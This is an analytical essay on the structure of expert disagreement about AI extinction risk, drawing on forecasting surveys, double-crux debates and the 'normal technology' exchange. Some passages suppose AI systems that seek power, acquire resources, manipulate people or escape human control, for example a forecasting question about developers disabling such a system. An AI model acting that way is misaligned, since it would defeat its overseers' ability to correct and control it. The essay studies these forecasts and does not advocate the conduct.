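In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that would raise that estimate considerably, usually at three successive dates, and said how much each event would change it. The result is a conditional tree, a simplified belief network in which every node is an event that may or may not happen. Interviewees learned the basics in about ten minutes.

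The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction from AI, spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then chose a shorter list, and the same eight spent about 20 minutes on each of its questions. Eleven concerned experts each rated a random part of the list.

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites (p = .025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but not statistically significant. The popular questions were a weak baseline, since people on those websites do not choose questions for what their answers would reveal about extinction. Two of them, about AI-made films and chess-playing language models, scored roughly zero.

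The gains were small in absolute terms. The best question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from voting, travelling or accessing their money, and it was worth 3.55% of the maximum to the average superforecaster. One person, for whom the question was worth 25%, raised that average considerably. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction estimate a hundredfold if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues advise against putting much weight on the ratings of individual questions, which is sensible with only eight raters.

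### Four assumptions behind a shared map

A shared map can reveal the crux of the dispute only if both sides agree on which propositions to include, give the words the same meaning and can estimate how strongly the propositions affect one another. A few propositions must also account for most of the disagreement. The claim that AI systems will pursue goals of their own is a good test of all four assumptions, because so much of the map depends on it.

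**The network assumes that both sides can assign credences to the same propositions.** Some people would not answer yes or no to G. Cottier and Shah's map includes an alternative called "comprehensive AI services", in which superhuman abilities come from a broad collection of specialised services instead of one agent. A person who expects this may think that asking what the first AGI will want is like asking what the economy wants. Others would withhold judgement because they find the concept of agency too vague. Neither group has a credence that fits into the pessimist's network. Similarly, a few of Carlsmith's reviewers did not accept his way of dividing the problem into six steps, and the model has no overall estimate for them.

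Anyone mapping the dispute must also choose which outcome to explain. Carlsmith lists things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, while Nate Soares of MIRI lists things that must all go right for people to avoid one. With a single probability for each step, anyone can translate one list into the other without changing the answer. But a long list of steps to disaster can miss other routes to it, and a long list of requirements for survival can miss ways people might survive without meeting them all.

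Comparing two people's credences in a proposition assumes that they mean the same thing by it. Cottier and Shah note that nobody has yet formalised "goal-directed". Suppose the optimist in the example meant a system that pursues a goal its makers never intended, while the pessimist meant any system that keeps working towards an objective when circumstances change. If the optimist adopted the broader definition, their credence in G might rise from 10% to 70%. They would still expect the same future, so their risk estimate would stay at 2.3%. But G would now include many harmless systems, so their estimate of the chance that people lose control if G is true would fall from 40% to 7.4%.

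The sensitivity analysis then gives a different result. If the pessimist adopts the optimist's credence in G, the pessimist's estimate falls only from 20.2% to 17.8%, but adopting the optimist's chance of losing control lowers it to 3.2%. The crux has moved from a node to a link only because the two people agreed on a definition. In the discussion chapter, Meyer counts this kind of discovery as a benefit of formal models, because a failed attempt to formalise an argument exposes ambiguities that readers had missed. That is fair, but it means people have to use the map to find out what they each mean before they can use it to locate their disagreement.

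Even the standard terms for advanced AI cause this problem. A comment on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a workshop that compared AGI with "transformative AI", which is defined by its effects on the world, and with Carlsmith's strategically aware planners. Researchers disagree about which of the three is hardest to build, so a forecast for one is a poor substitute for a forecast for another.

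Jackson and colleagues report that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates of the links from experts, even for ordinary networks. In this dispute, people do not always agree on the direction of a link. McCaslin and colleagues asked what it would mean if no aligned AGI existed by 2070, where "aligned" means that the system does well on safety tests and experts trust it. This raised the concerned experts' estimates of extinction by a factor of 1.5 on average and lowered the superforecasters' by a factor of 0.8. The superforecasters probably took it as a sign that there would be no AGI at all, while the experts took it as a sign that AGI would exist and be dangerous.

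People also have trouble guessing how other people's beliefs are linked. Before the main survey, the researchers asked five colleagues who knew the concerned experts well to pick the questions that would matter most to them. For 2030, the colleagues' rankings had a strong negative correlation with the ratings the experts then gave. The expert sample was tiny, so this may be partly noise, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to map the other side's beliefs for them.

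**A few propositions account for most of the disagreement.** One of the institute's questions, which is close to G, is whether by 2050 developers will have to disable an AI at a cost of more than $5 million after it seeks power, for instance by acquiring resources or manipulating people. The superforecasters put the chance at 38% and the experts at 54%, a modest difference given that their average estimates of the chance of extinction were 0.25% and 16.8%.

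If the event happened, the superforecasters' estimate would rise by a factor of 2.4, to about 0.6%, and the experts' by a factor of 1.4, to about 24%. Splitting the gap between the groups into a credence part and a conditional part, as in the earlier examples, attributes only about 1.2 of its 16.6 percentage points to the different chances they give the event. The other 93% comes from differences in what they think the risk would be with or without it. This is a rough calculation from the averages of groups of eight and five people, but better data would have to be very different to reverse the result.

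A pessimist could object that the event is a poor stand-in for G, since an AI might pursue its own goals for years without anyone noticing. That may be right. If so, the disagreement could still be concentrated in one proposition, but neither side could check that proposition by waiting for the event.

Several warnings together would not close the gap between the two groups' estimates either. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk for all 16 combinations of answers to four of their most informative questions, including the one about power-seeking. By then their average estimate had risen to 0.94%, mostly because one person had raised theirs from 1% to 4.2%. If all four events happened, the average would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%. The concerned experts' estimate was already 16.8% with none of the four.

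Sensitivity analysis also has a weakness that no extra question can fix. Swapping one number at a time assumes that a person could change their mind about that number and keep all the others. The MTAIR model of Carlsmith's argument likewise treats uncertainty about each step as independent of uncertainty about the others, although the article says this is probably false. A pessimist who gave up G might also decide they had been too gloomy about people's ability to keep control. G would then matter more to them than the table suggests, and the diagram doesn't show how much more.

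## The argument that many weak considerations add up

A map of the dispute is most useful if a few propositions account for most of the disagreement. Gregory Lewis, a writer who used to work in public health, argued in a 2017 essay that careful people's disagreements about hard questions rarely have that structure. The essay, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, criticized double crux, the method of searching for one proposition on which both sides' views depend. It isn't about AI risk, but if Lewis is right, the disagreement between pessimists and optimists is probably spread across many considerations.

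### Why single cruxes should be rare

Lewis starts with his own credences on whether God exists, whether MIRI does good work and whether Britain should raise its top rate of income tax, each of which comes from weighing many considerations on both sides. Losing the most important one would sometimes make him switch sides, but often it wouldn't.

If careful people generally think like this, cruxes in the strict sense are rare. Shared cruxes must be rarer still, because both people need to have the same one. If one belief in five had a crux, independently for each person, only one disagreement in 25 would have cruxes on both sides, and some of those cruxes wouldn't match. Lewis imagines an atheist and a theist discussing the evidential argument from evil, which holds that the suffering in the world makes God's existence unlikely. The atheist would probably remain an atheist if he decided that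 the argument failed, and the theist might still think God likely on other grounds if she decided that it worked.

A question can also be a crux for one side of a disagreement but not the other. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about the quality of MIRI's research. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but he thought Shulman could lose and still reasonably keep a favourable view of MIRI, because that view might depend on other evidence. The opponents the Forecasting Research Institute brought together to discuss AI risk also had different cruxes.

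Lewis thinks the best reasoners he knows mostly disagree about how much a consideration counts, and seldom about which side it supports. For example, he might find the argument from evil persuasive, while a more convinced atheist finds it overwhelming. Double crux allows for differences in confidence, but Lewis doubts that two people can pin down a crux for the difference between "somewhat confident" and "almost certain". And if any shift in credence counts as changing your mind, every consideration is a crux, which makes the term useless.

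Calculating the value of information addresses that last complaint, because it lets people rank considerations by how much they matter. It doesn't address the others, and the ranking may show that every consideration matters only a little. The point about degree is especially relevant to AI risk, because a pessimist at 20% and an optimist at 0.12% both think that catastrophe probably won't happen and disagree only about how unlikely it is.

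Lewis later proposed a way to test whether a claimed crux is real. If a belief B can be true only if its crux C is true, nobody should be more confident in B than in C. Someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, but only 60% sure that it would cause a recession, can't be treating the recession as a strict crux. Lewis offered to bet, at odds of 5 to 1 in the other side's favour, that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the method would break this rule.

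The test is too strict, though. Suppose someone gives C a 60% chance, and would give B 95% if C were true and 45% if it were false. Their credence in B is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 75%, which is higher than their credence in C. They fail the test, but learning that C is false would still lead them to think B more likely false than true. Most people would call C a crux.

### Ten considerations and a factor of 208

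The institute's two groups had median estimates of 20% and 0.12%. In odds, these are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, so they differ by a factor of about 208. Many small differences can produce a gap this large. Suppose the estimates depend on ten independent considerations, and on each one the pessimist leans further towards catastrophe than the optimist by a factor of 1.705. Multiplying the ten factors together gives about 208.

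A factor of 1.7 is weak evidence, enough to move someone from 50% to 63%. The table shows what happens if one person concedes some of the ten considerations, adopting the other person's weight for those and keeping their own for the rest.

| Considerations conceded | Optimist's estimate | Pessimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.20% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 0.59% | 4.8% |
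| 5 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.12% |

An optimist who concedes one of the ten arguments outright moves from 0.12% to 0.20%. A pessimist who concedes one drops from 20% to about 13%, which is a much larger change in percentage points but still leaves them at more than a hundred times the optimist's 0.12%. In log-odds, either concession closes a tenth of the gap, so one person would have to concede five arguments to close half of it.

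So two people could argue honestly for weeks, change their minds about something important, and still disagree almost as much as when they started, even if neither is stubborn or irrational.

### What Lewis recommends instead

Lewis prefers the way he has seen some exceptionally able philosophers discuss things. It goes roughly like this:

1. Two people notice that their credences in some claim are far apart.
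2. Each names the considerations that seem to them to push hardest towards a higher or lower credence.
3. They rank these by how much discussing each could move someone's credence, which depends partly on how much they disagree about it and how firmly they hold their views.
4. They discuss the considerations in that order, and move on when the current one promises less than the next.

People who disagree don't have to find a shared proposition, or one important enough to settle the question. This approach is close to ranking questions by their value of information, weighed against the time each one takes.

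Under the procedure, people should avoid even some real double cruxes. A utilitarian judges acts by their consequences, while a deontologist thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Both may know that this difference causes their disagreement about euthanasia. But neither expects a conversation to overturn the other's moral theory, so they discuss something on which one of them might change their mind. Lewis also thinks people should often stop talking and read about the topic.

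His evidence that this works better is that he has watched talented people do it. He criticises CFAR for relying on the same sort of evidence, and he concedes that only the very best philosophers show the pattern. Still, the procedure has the advantage that it doesn't fail when there is no crux to find.

### Tyre's Moon

Eli Tyre, who had recently done more work on double crux than anyone else at CFAR, agreed with much of the essay. He accepted that sophisticated people usually balance many considerations, but he thought a single crux could still underlie them. As a toy example, he has many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks, experiments he did at school and his general trust in science. Refuting any one of these would hardly change his mind. But if he learned that he was standing on the Moon, where the figure is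 about 1.6, they would all become irrelevant at once, even though the textbooks would still be right about the Earth.

Tyre thinks that in many stubborn disagreements, two people agree about the evidence but disagree about which evidence matters. He describes arguing with someone who sees no point in cutting carbon emissions. You explain the damage that global warming will do, and they agree with all of it, but they expect the damage to be so bad that only geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, can help. No further evidence about the damage would have changed their mind.

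If all ten considerations depend on one assumption, the disagreement is fully concentrated in that assumption, even though the two people and their reasons are the same as before. The optimist's reasons might include that companies lose money on products that misbehave, that governments regulate after accidents, and that engineers have fixed faults in earlier software. All of these work only if AI improves gradually enough for people to notice its faults while they can still fix them. If the optimist gave up that assumption, all ten weights would change together. Ten factors of about 1.7 still multiply to 208, so the optimist's estimate would rise from 0.12% to 20%. A pessimist who came to accept the assumption would move from 20% to 0.12%.

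People can also have degrees of confidence in the assumption. Say the optimist and the pessimist both put the risk at 0.1% if progress is gradual in this sense, and at 25% if it isn't. The pessimist's overall 20% then implies an 80% chance that the assumption is false, and the optimist's 0.12% implies a chance of about one in 1,250. The optimist's confidence is extreme for a claim about the future of technology, but natural for someone who has never thought to question it. If the optimist decided there was a 5% chance the assumption was wrong, their estimate would rise about elevenfold, to 1.3%. By comparison, conceding one of ten independent considerations would less than double the estimate.

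However, nobody can yet check whether AI will improve gradually all the way to superhuman ability, whereas you can check whether you are on the Moon by looking out of the window. To explain the dispute, an assumption like this must also go unnoticed, or survive being noticed, through a long argument with people who reject it. The superforecasters in the institute's tournament barely changed their forecasts after such an argument, so if a single assumption does underlie the dispute, pointing it out is probably not enough to settle it.

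### Whether the considerations are independent

Lewis and Tyre could both accept this arithmetic. They differ about how often the considerations behind a disagreement are independent, and there are good examples on both sides.

*Death by a Single Cut*, another LessWrong post, goes further than Tyre and argues that people who can't reduce a belief to its cruxes don't know why they believe it. Readers replied with counterexamples. One imagined believing that their friend Albert had converted to Christianity, because Albert had said so and their friend Beth said he had told her too. If the conversation with Albert turned out to have been a vivid dream, Beth's report would still be good evidence, so neither piece of evidence is a crux. Another imagined a plan with 300 separate problems, each with a 5% chance of ruining it. The plan has about one chance in five million of succeeding, but no single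 problem is enough reason to reject it.

The Albert example works only if Beth heard the news from Albert himself and not from the person who had the dream. The same reader pointed out that mathematicians have several different proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A mistake in one wouldn't affect the others, so to change the reader's mind you would have to show that mathematics as a whole is unreliable. Even independent proofs therefore share an assumption, but it can't serve as a crux because nobody disputes it. Similarly, all of a person's reasons for any belief assume that the person isn't dreaming. To defend double crux, Tyre needs a shared assumption that the two sides would disagree about.

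*New post: Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* gives a general argument for expecting a disagreement to have a crux. If Alice's and Bob's beliefs depended on 50 independent factors, it would be a strange coincidence for most of them to point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob. It makes more sense that some underlying belief tilts them all, and that belief is the crux.

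This is a good argument, and it works against the ten considerations too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person leans towards worry or reassurance on each of the ten, with a factor of 1.7 between the two leanings. Two people picked at random would agree on about five, and their differences on the rest would partly cancel out. Their odds would typically differ by a factor of about three, roughly the gap between 10% and 3%. For their odds to differ by a factor of 208, one would have to lean towards worry on all ten and the other towards reassurance on all ten, which would happen to about one pair in half a million. For chance alone to make gaps of 208 typical, each consideration would need a factor of about 11, which is enough to take someone from 50% to 92% and would make it close to being a crux.

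Lewis could reply that the institute chose its participants because they disagreed. If ten independent considerations each had an even chance of pushing a person towards worry or reassurance, about one person in a thousand would be pushed towards worry by all ten, and about one towards reassurance by all ten. Selection can therefore explain a few extreme individuals, but it has more trouble explaining two whole groups this far apart, so some correlation between the considerations seems likely.

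But considerations can be correlated for reasons other than a belief. Someone might lean towards worry on ten considerations because they are anxious by temperament, or because their friends worry. The conclusion might also have come first. In a reply to Lewis, Sabien suggested that most people switch views suddenly, then reinterpret the old evidence and add justifications that their new view doesn't depend on. If so, refuting those justifications one at a time wouldn't change their minds, and an experiment designed to test them would waste money.

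Mixed cases seem the most plausible for AI risk. If half of each consideration's effect on the log-odds scale came from a shared assumption and half was independent, settling that assumption in the pessimist's favour would raise the optimist's estimate to 1.7%. That would be a much larger change than any other single concession could produce, but it would still leave the estimate well short of 20%.

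It is hard to tell by introspection whether your arguments are independent or rest on a shared assumption. An optimist who imagines losing one argument and keeping the other nine will predict a move to about 0.20%, whether or not a hidden assumption supports all ten. The number of reasons someone lists doesn't help much either. Sabien notes that people trying to win an argument may bury their real crux in a list of eleven supporting points, perhaps without realising it.

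If someone quickly concedes an argument you thought was decisive but barely changes their view, Tyre takes that as a sign of a hidden crux. One such concession tells you little, because the table shows the same small shift for independent considerations. But if the considerations are independent, an optimist who concedes five of them should end up with an estimate about 14 times as high. If their estimate stays near 0.12%, something other than those five considerations was keeping it low, and it's worth trying to find out what.

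### How often double cruxes turn up

In the reply to Lewis, Sabien also said how common double cruxes would have to be for the method to be useful. Sabien would value it highly if people could find one in 40% to 70% of disagreements, still consider it quite valuable at 25% to 40%, and lean towards abandoning it at 10% to 25%. A figure below 10% would be confusing, because it would conflict with what CFAR's instructors had seen in their workshops.

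CFAR had figures from 124 workshop participants, who paired off, found a topic they disagreed on and tried the method for about 20 minutes. Of these, 49% said they had found a double crux, which is well within Sabien's top range. Those who found one rated their conversations 8.08 out of 10 on average, against 7.56 for everyone else, so finding a double crux made only a modest difference to how valuable people thought the conversation was.

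Lewis distrusts this kind of evidence because the participants had often paid a lot to attend and had enjoyed themselves, and the people collecting the ratings had developed the technique. Nobody independently checked whether what each pair found was a crux for both people. His test, or a less strict version of it, would have been an easy way to do that.

Even if the 49% is accurate, it probably overstates how often the method would work on AI risk. Tyre thinks double crux works best for two people who have to make a real decision together and have strong gut feelings about it. Sabien expected regular LessWrong readers to get less out of the method than the average workshop participant, because they try harder to base their beliefs on many pieces of evidence. If so, superforecasters should get even less out of it.

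## Worldviews that shape how evidence is read

Some people in the AI risk dispute think the two sides are divided by something bigger than an assumption and harder to state, because it includes the words each side uses and what it counts as evidence. A person can state an assumption like Tyre's Moon in one sentence, and if they give it up, they can see which of their reasons depended on it.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by a worldview

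This account draws most on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great changes over decades, and they expect people and institutions to stay in control throughout. They oppose the view of AI as a coming superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything. In a note to readers, they describe their goal as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition".

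In this account, a worldview is a set of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods of finding things out, predictions and possibly values that reinforce one another and form "a tight bundle". If the dispute over AI risk is between worldviews in this sense, the individual disagreements are connected.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe their arguments with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon outstrip people. The team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and treats its defenders' lack of a scenario as a weakness of the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor think detailed scenarios make sense only within the *AI 2027* team's worldview, because they themselves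 expect political and institutional choices to decide which of many futures happens.

The two sides also disagree about which events count as evidence. Many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing when it came out in August 2025, and interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* surged. They called the surge strange. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities improve quickly, so a weak model doesn't support their view, and a breakthrough the next day wouldn't count against it. The *AI 2027* team expects improving abilities to speed up AI research, so either event should matter to them.

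### Whether mixing the two views is inconsistent

Many readers have looked for a position between the two worldviews. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing them risks "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because each rests on its own account of how technology changes society. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

Some combinations of these views are inconsistent, such as believing both that outside obstacles will limit any AI, however capable, and that a self-improving AI will soon overcome them. But someone can consistently expect hospitals and factories to adopt AI slowly and still fear a disaster that begins inside an AI company.

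Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this later in the guide. They argue that AI will change the economy slowly because people and organisations take time to adapt, and that people can control AI without first aligning it (giving it the right goals). They say these two arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that their views form a tight bundle. The argument about control also bears much more directly on existential risk, so someone could accept everything they say about the economy and still be pessimistic about that risk.

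### Whether self-improving AI is a crux

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to *AI as Normal Technology* in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He describes the biggest disagreement as "paradigmatic". His team expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. They think this would produce systems so capable that present estimates of AI's limits would become irrelevant. He calls recursive self-improvement the "key point of disagreement" and complains that the essay treats it as a side issue.

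Narayanan and Kapoor respond that self-improvement isn't a crux for them. They think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. People would still have to run drug trials, change laws and reorganise workplaces. They barely discussed self-improvement for this reason, though in 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to achieving it.

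The two people in this exchange disagree about whether a sufficiently capable AI could get past the outside limits, a question they both understand even though they may seem to be talking past each other. Alexander thinks it could. He argues that AI companies are lightly regulated and quick to use their own models, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't hold up AI research. Once they had a superintelligence, it could help with the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. He also doubts that slow learning from experience is a fixed limit. Developers have spent two decades on self-driving cars, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, which suggests to him that machines could learn from far less data than they do now.

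In terms of the earlier arithmetic, most of this argument is about what would follow from self-improvement, and only part of it is about how likely self-improvement is. Waiting to see whether self-improvement happens would answer the question of likelihood but might leave open what would follow.

Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. They can still deny that self-improvement is a crux under the strict definition, but not on a graded measure such as the value of information, because they have said that learning whether it happens would change their confidence.

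Narayanan's position seems to have moved a little since then. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor applied their thesis "even in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement". In a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He also invited his audience to place themselves on a "spectrum" between the two views, which is more accommodating than the warning against mixing them.

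He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because reorganising work takes decades. Factory owners needed about 40 years to learn that electricity let them rearrange the whole building instead of just replacing the steam engine. The new wording brings him closer to Alexander on what would matter, though the wording of a lecture about jobs is only weak evidence of his view.

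### One prediction, two readings

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also make a testable prediction. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that much of the error in such tasks comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove, and that trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

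Alexander accepts that forecasting accuracy has a limit but sees no reason to place it at the human level. He notes that human performance keeps improving. Around 1985, the psychologist Philip Tetlock started the research that later identified superforecasters, and by about 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus had developed better ways to combine people's predictions. Anyone who had declared a maximum earlier would have been wrong. He adds that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests.

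Narayanan and Kapoor think Alexander's response misses their point because they don't define human ability by biology. They think people are capable because they have mastered tools, including AI, so better polling and software increase human ability too. Alexander uses history to show that people were nowhere near a ceiling, but Narayanan and Kapoor see the same history as an example of people with tools continuing to improve. After reading his response several times, they still found it hard to work out exactly where they and Alexander agreed and disagreed.

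Much of the confusion comes from one undefined term, "trained humans". If they may use any AI available, people can always match the AI by copying its answers, and the prediction is almost impossible to refute. The original wording avoids this by specifying "simple automated tools". A competition between an AI system and teams limited to polling averages and spreadsheets would test the prediction.

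A year later, a LessWrong writer argued in *AI is not normal technology* that events were already falsifying both predictions. On forecasting, the writer cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models have passed the median member of the public and trail superforecasters by about 20%, with parity likely by mid-2027 if the trend continues. The prediction was that AI won't do meaningfully better than expert teams, so parity wouldn't refute it, but another year or two of the same trend might. On persuasion, they cite a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates. This is weaker evidence, because winning a debate is different from getting someone to act against their own interests.

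The writer also thinks that pairing people with tools has failed before. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for two decades that a person working with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, according to the writer, the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such examples that enormous amounts of computation help in chess but not in forecasting. This disagreement is much narrower than one between worldviews, and both sides could say what evidence would settle it.

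### What Quine, Kuhn and Fogelin would predict

Philosophers were discussing bundles of belief long before anyone applied the idea to AI. W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body", so individual statements don't each have their own set of observations that would confirm or refute them. If a planet turns up in the wrong place, logic alone doesn't determine whether an astronomer should reject the theory of gravity, suppose that an unseen planet is pulling on it, or blame the telescope.

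If AI risk works this way, each side can reasonably keep its central claim after a failed prediction by giving up a less important one. Suppose an optimist is 90% confident that AI has little room to beat trained people at most real-world tasks, and separately 60% confident that forecasting is typical of those tasks. An AI then beats the best human teams at forecasting, which had a 5% chance of happening if both claims are true and a 50% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the optimist's confidence that forecasting is typical should fall from 60% to 22%, but their confidence in the general claim should fall only from 90% to 81%. Even if AI keeps winning at forecasting, their confidence in the general claim should never fall below 78%, because they will come to regard forecasting as an exception.

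A pessimist who starts out 10% confident in the general claim, and agrees with the optimist about everything else, ends up 5% confident in it. The pessimist's confidence that forecasting is typical falls only from 60% to 58%. The optimist and the pessimist have followed the same rule but blame different beliefs for the same result.

Quine's point fits this dispute well, but it fits every other empirical dispute too, including those that people settle, so it can't explain why this one has lasted. Engineers who disagree about why a bridge fell can test a sample of the steel separately, and people who disagree about AI risk could similarly test AI on other tasks. An optimist can treat forecasting as an exception, but if they also made exceptions for persuasion and several other tasks, the general claim would have little content.

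Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) makes the stronger claim that scientists with rival paradigms use some of the same words in different senses and judge solutions by partly different standards. A paradigm is a body of accepted achievements from which scientists learn which problems matter and what a good solution looks like. Scientists usually work within one paradigm, and results that don't fit it pile up until enough of the field adopts a rival. Kuhn called such paradigms "incommensurable", a term he borrowed from mathematics, where it means having no common measure. He thought scientists often change paradigms all at once, much as a drawing of a duck can suddenly look like a rabbit.

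If disagreement about AI risk were like this, we would expect opponents to misread each other's key terms, disagree about which questions are worth asking, and change their minds wholesale or not at all. The exchange with Alexander shows some of each. The two sides mean different things by "human ability", Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect that if they are wrong, they are wrong wholesale.

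Comparing the two views to Kuhn's paradigms still gives both too much credit. Kuhn's paradigms won acceptance by solving problems, as Newton's did with the orbits of the planets. Neither *AI 2027* nor the normal technology essay has a record like that, although defenders of each can point to individual successes. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, with "eerily accurate" predictions in 2021 about the technology, but say that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong in direction. Both sides accept that way of scoring predictions. When Alexander misread "human ability", Narayanan and Kapoor explained what they meant in a few paragraphs of ordinary English, which suggests that translating between the two views is tedious but possible. Kuhn later insisted that people can compare incommensurable theories, and that scientists share values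 such as accuracy and simplicity but weigh them differently.

In "The Logic of Deep Disagreements" (1985), Robert Fogelin argued that ordinary arguments work only because people share a background of beliefs and ways of settling disputes. A disagreement is deep when it comes from a clash in that background. Stubbornness or strong feeling doesn't make it deep. For example, two people may agree on every biological fact about a fetus and still disagree about abortion. Both can be consistent, well informed and free of prejudice, yet neither can appeal to anything the other accepts that would settle the question. Fogelin concluded that argument can't resolve deep disagreements because they undermine the shared background it needs, so people are left with persuasion by other means.

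If the AI risk dispute were deep, looking for cruxes would be a waste of time. The part most likely to be deep is the argument over whether probabilities of an AI catastrophe mean anything. Narayanan and Kapoor think a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so they regard the numbers as ungrounded personal judgments. Someone who holds this view strictly has no risk estimate, so the value of information and the value of discrimination can't be calculated for them.

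Alexander replies that nuclear war has no such grounding either, though Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to talk about its probability. The middle half of Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 between 16% and 40%. Alexander also thinks people have to act on rough judgments, and compares those who dismiss AI risk as speculative with people in early 2020 who wouldn't prepare for a pandemic because nobody had proved that Covid would spread beyond China.

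This is a dispute about standards, but the two sides' standards don't clash completely. Narayanan and Kapoor say they aim to describe the "median outcome", and a median is the midpoint of a probability distribution over outcomes. They also call catastrophic misalignment speculative partly because they think research could show whether the assumptions behind it hold. People in a deep disagreement in Fogelin's sense wouldn't expect research to help, or conversation to help much. But Narayanan and Kapoor report having 8 to 10 moderated discussions in a year and finding them more useful than written replies. In November 2025 they also published a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team.

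### Whether a worldview is just one large crux

If a person's worldview produces all their judgments, perhaps the worldview itself is the crux, and people only need to argue about that. The journalist Derek Thompson comes close to this view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He thinks the most urgent disputes about AI policy are fundamentally about whether AI is "normal".

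"Is AI a normal technology?" combines several questions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses the phrase to describe current AI, predict its future and prescribe how to treat it, and a person could accept any one of these claims without the others. Narayanan and Kapoor say they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had got their point across. In the 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk objected that a technology on the scale of electricity still seemed "pretty abnormal" to him. He and Narayanan could agree about every effect of AI and still disagree about whether to call it normal.

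Some critics of the "normal technology" label do not belong to the other camp. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, offer a third view and criticise writers who imagine AI dissolving human institutions. Watters (2026) objects to the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series of critical perspectives on AI in education.

The table separates four of the questions that the label combines and shows the answers from the 2025 exchange alongside those of the LessWrong writer.

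| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project | *AI is not normal technology* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI take decades to transform the economy? | Yes | No, the most aggressive adopters will set the pace | Possibly, but this doesn't make AI normal |
| Could self-improving AI get past outside limits? | No | Yes | AI could be abnormal without a fast takeoff |
| Can people control advanced AI without aligning it? | Yes, and it isn't especially hard | Only while AI is close to human level | Perhaps not, and the problem may have no solution |
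| Can AI clearly beat trained teams at forecasting? | No | Probably, though perhaps not by much | It is on course to match superforecasters by mid-2027 |

The LessWrong writer accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about slow adoption but still agrees with Alexander about the danger. A yes-or-no answer to whether AI is normal would hide this combination of views, which is the one that matters for existential risk.

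Evidence bears on whether AI is "normal" only through specific matters such as adoption or control, so nobody could settle the larger question without settling some of these. But they may not need to settle them all. Suppose someone is 95% sure of the normal technology view. They think each of its specific claims is 90% likely to hold if the view is right and 20% likely if it is wrong, and that the claims are otherwise independent. If one claim fails, their confidence in the view drops to 70%. If a second fails, it drops to 23%, and their confidence in each untested claim is down to 36%, from 87% at the start. A third failure lowers their confidence in the view to about 4%.

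In a bundle like this, one failed prediction weakens the view a little, and a second can undermine the rest of it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest as much when they say they would probably be wrong wholesale. But this assumes that the person counts each failure against the view. The optimist in the earlier example treated forecasting as an exception and kept the general claim almost intact.

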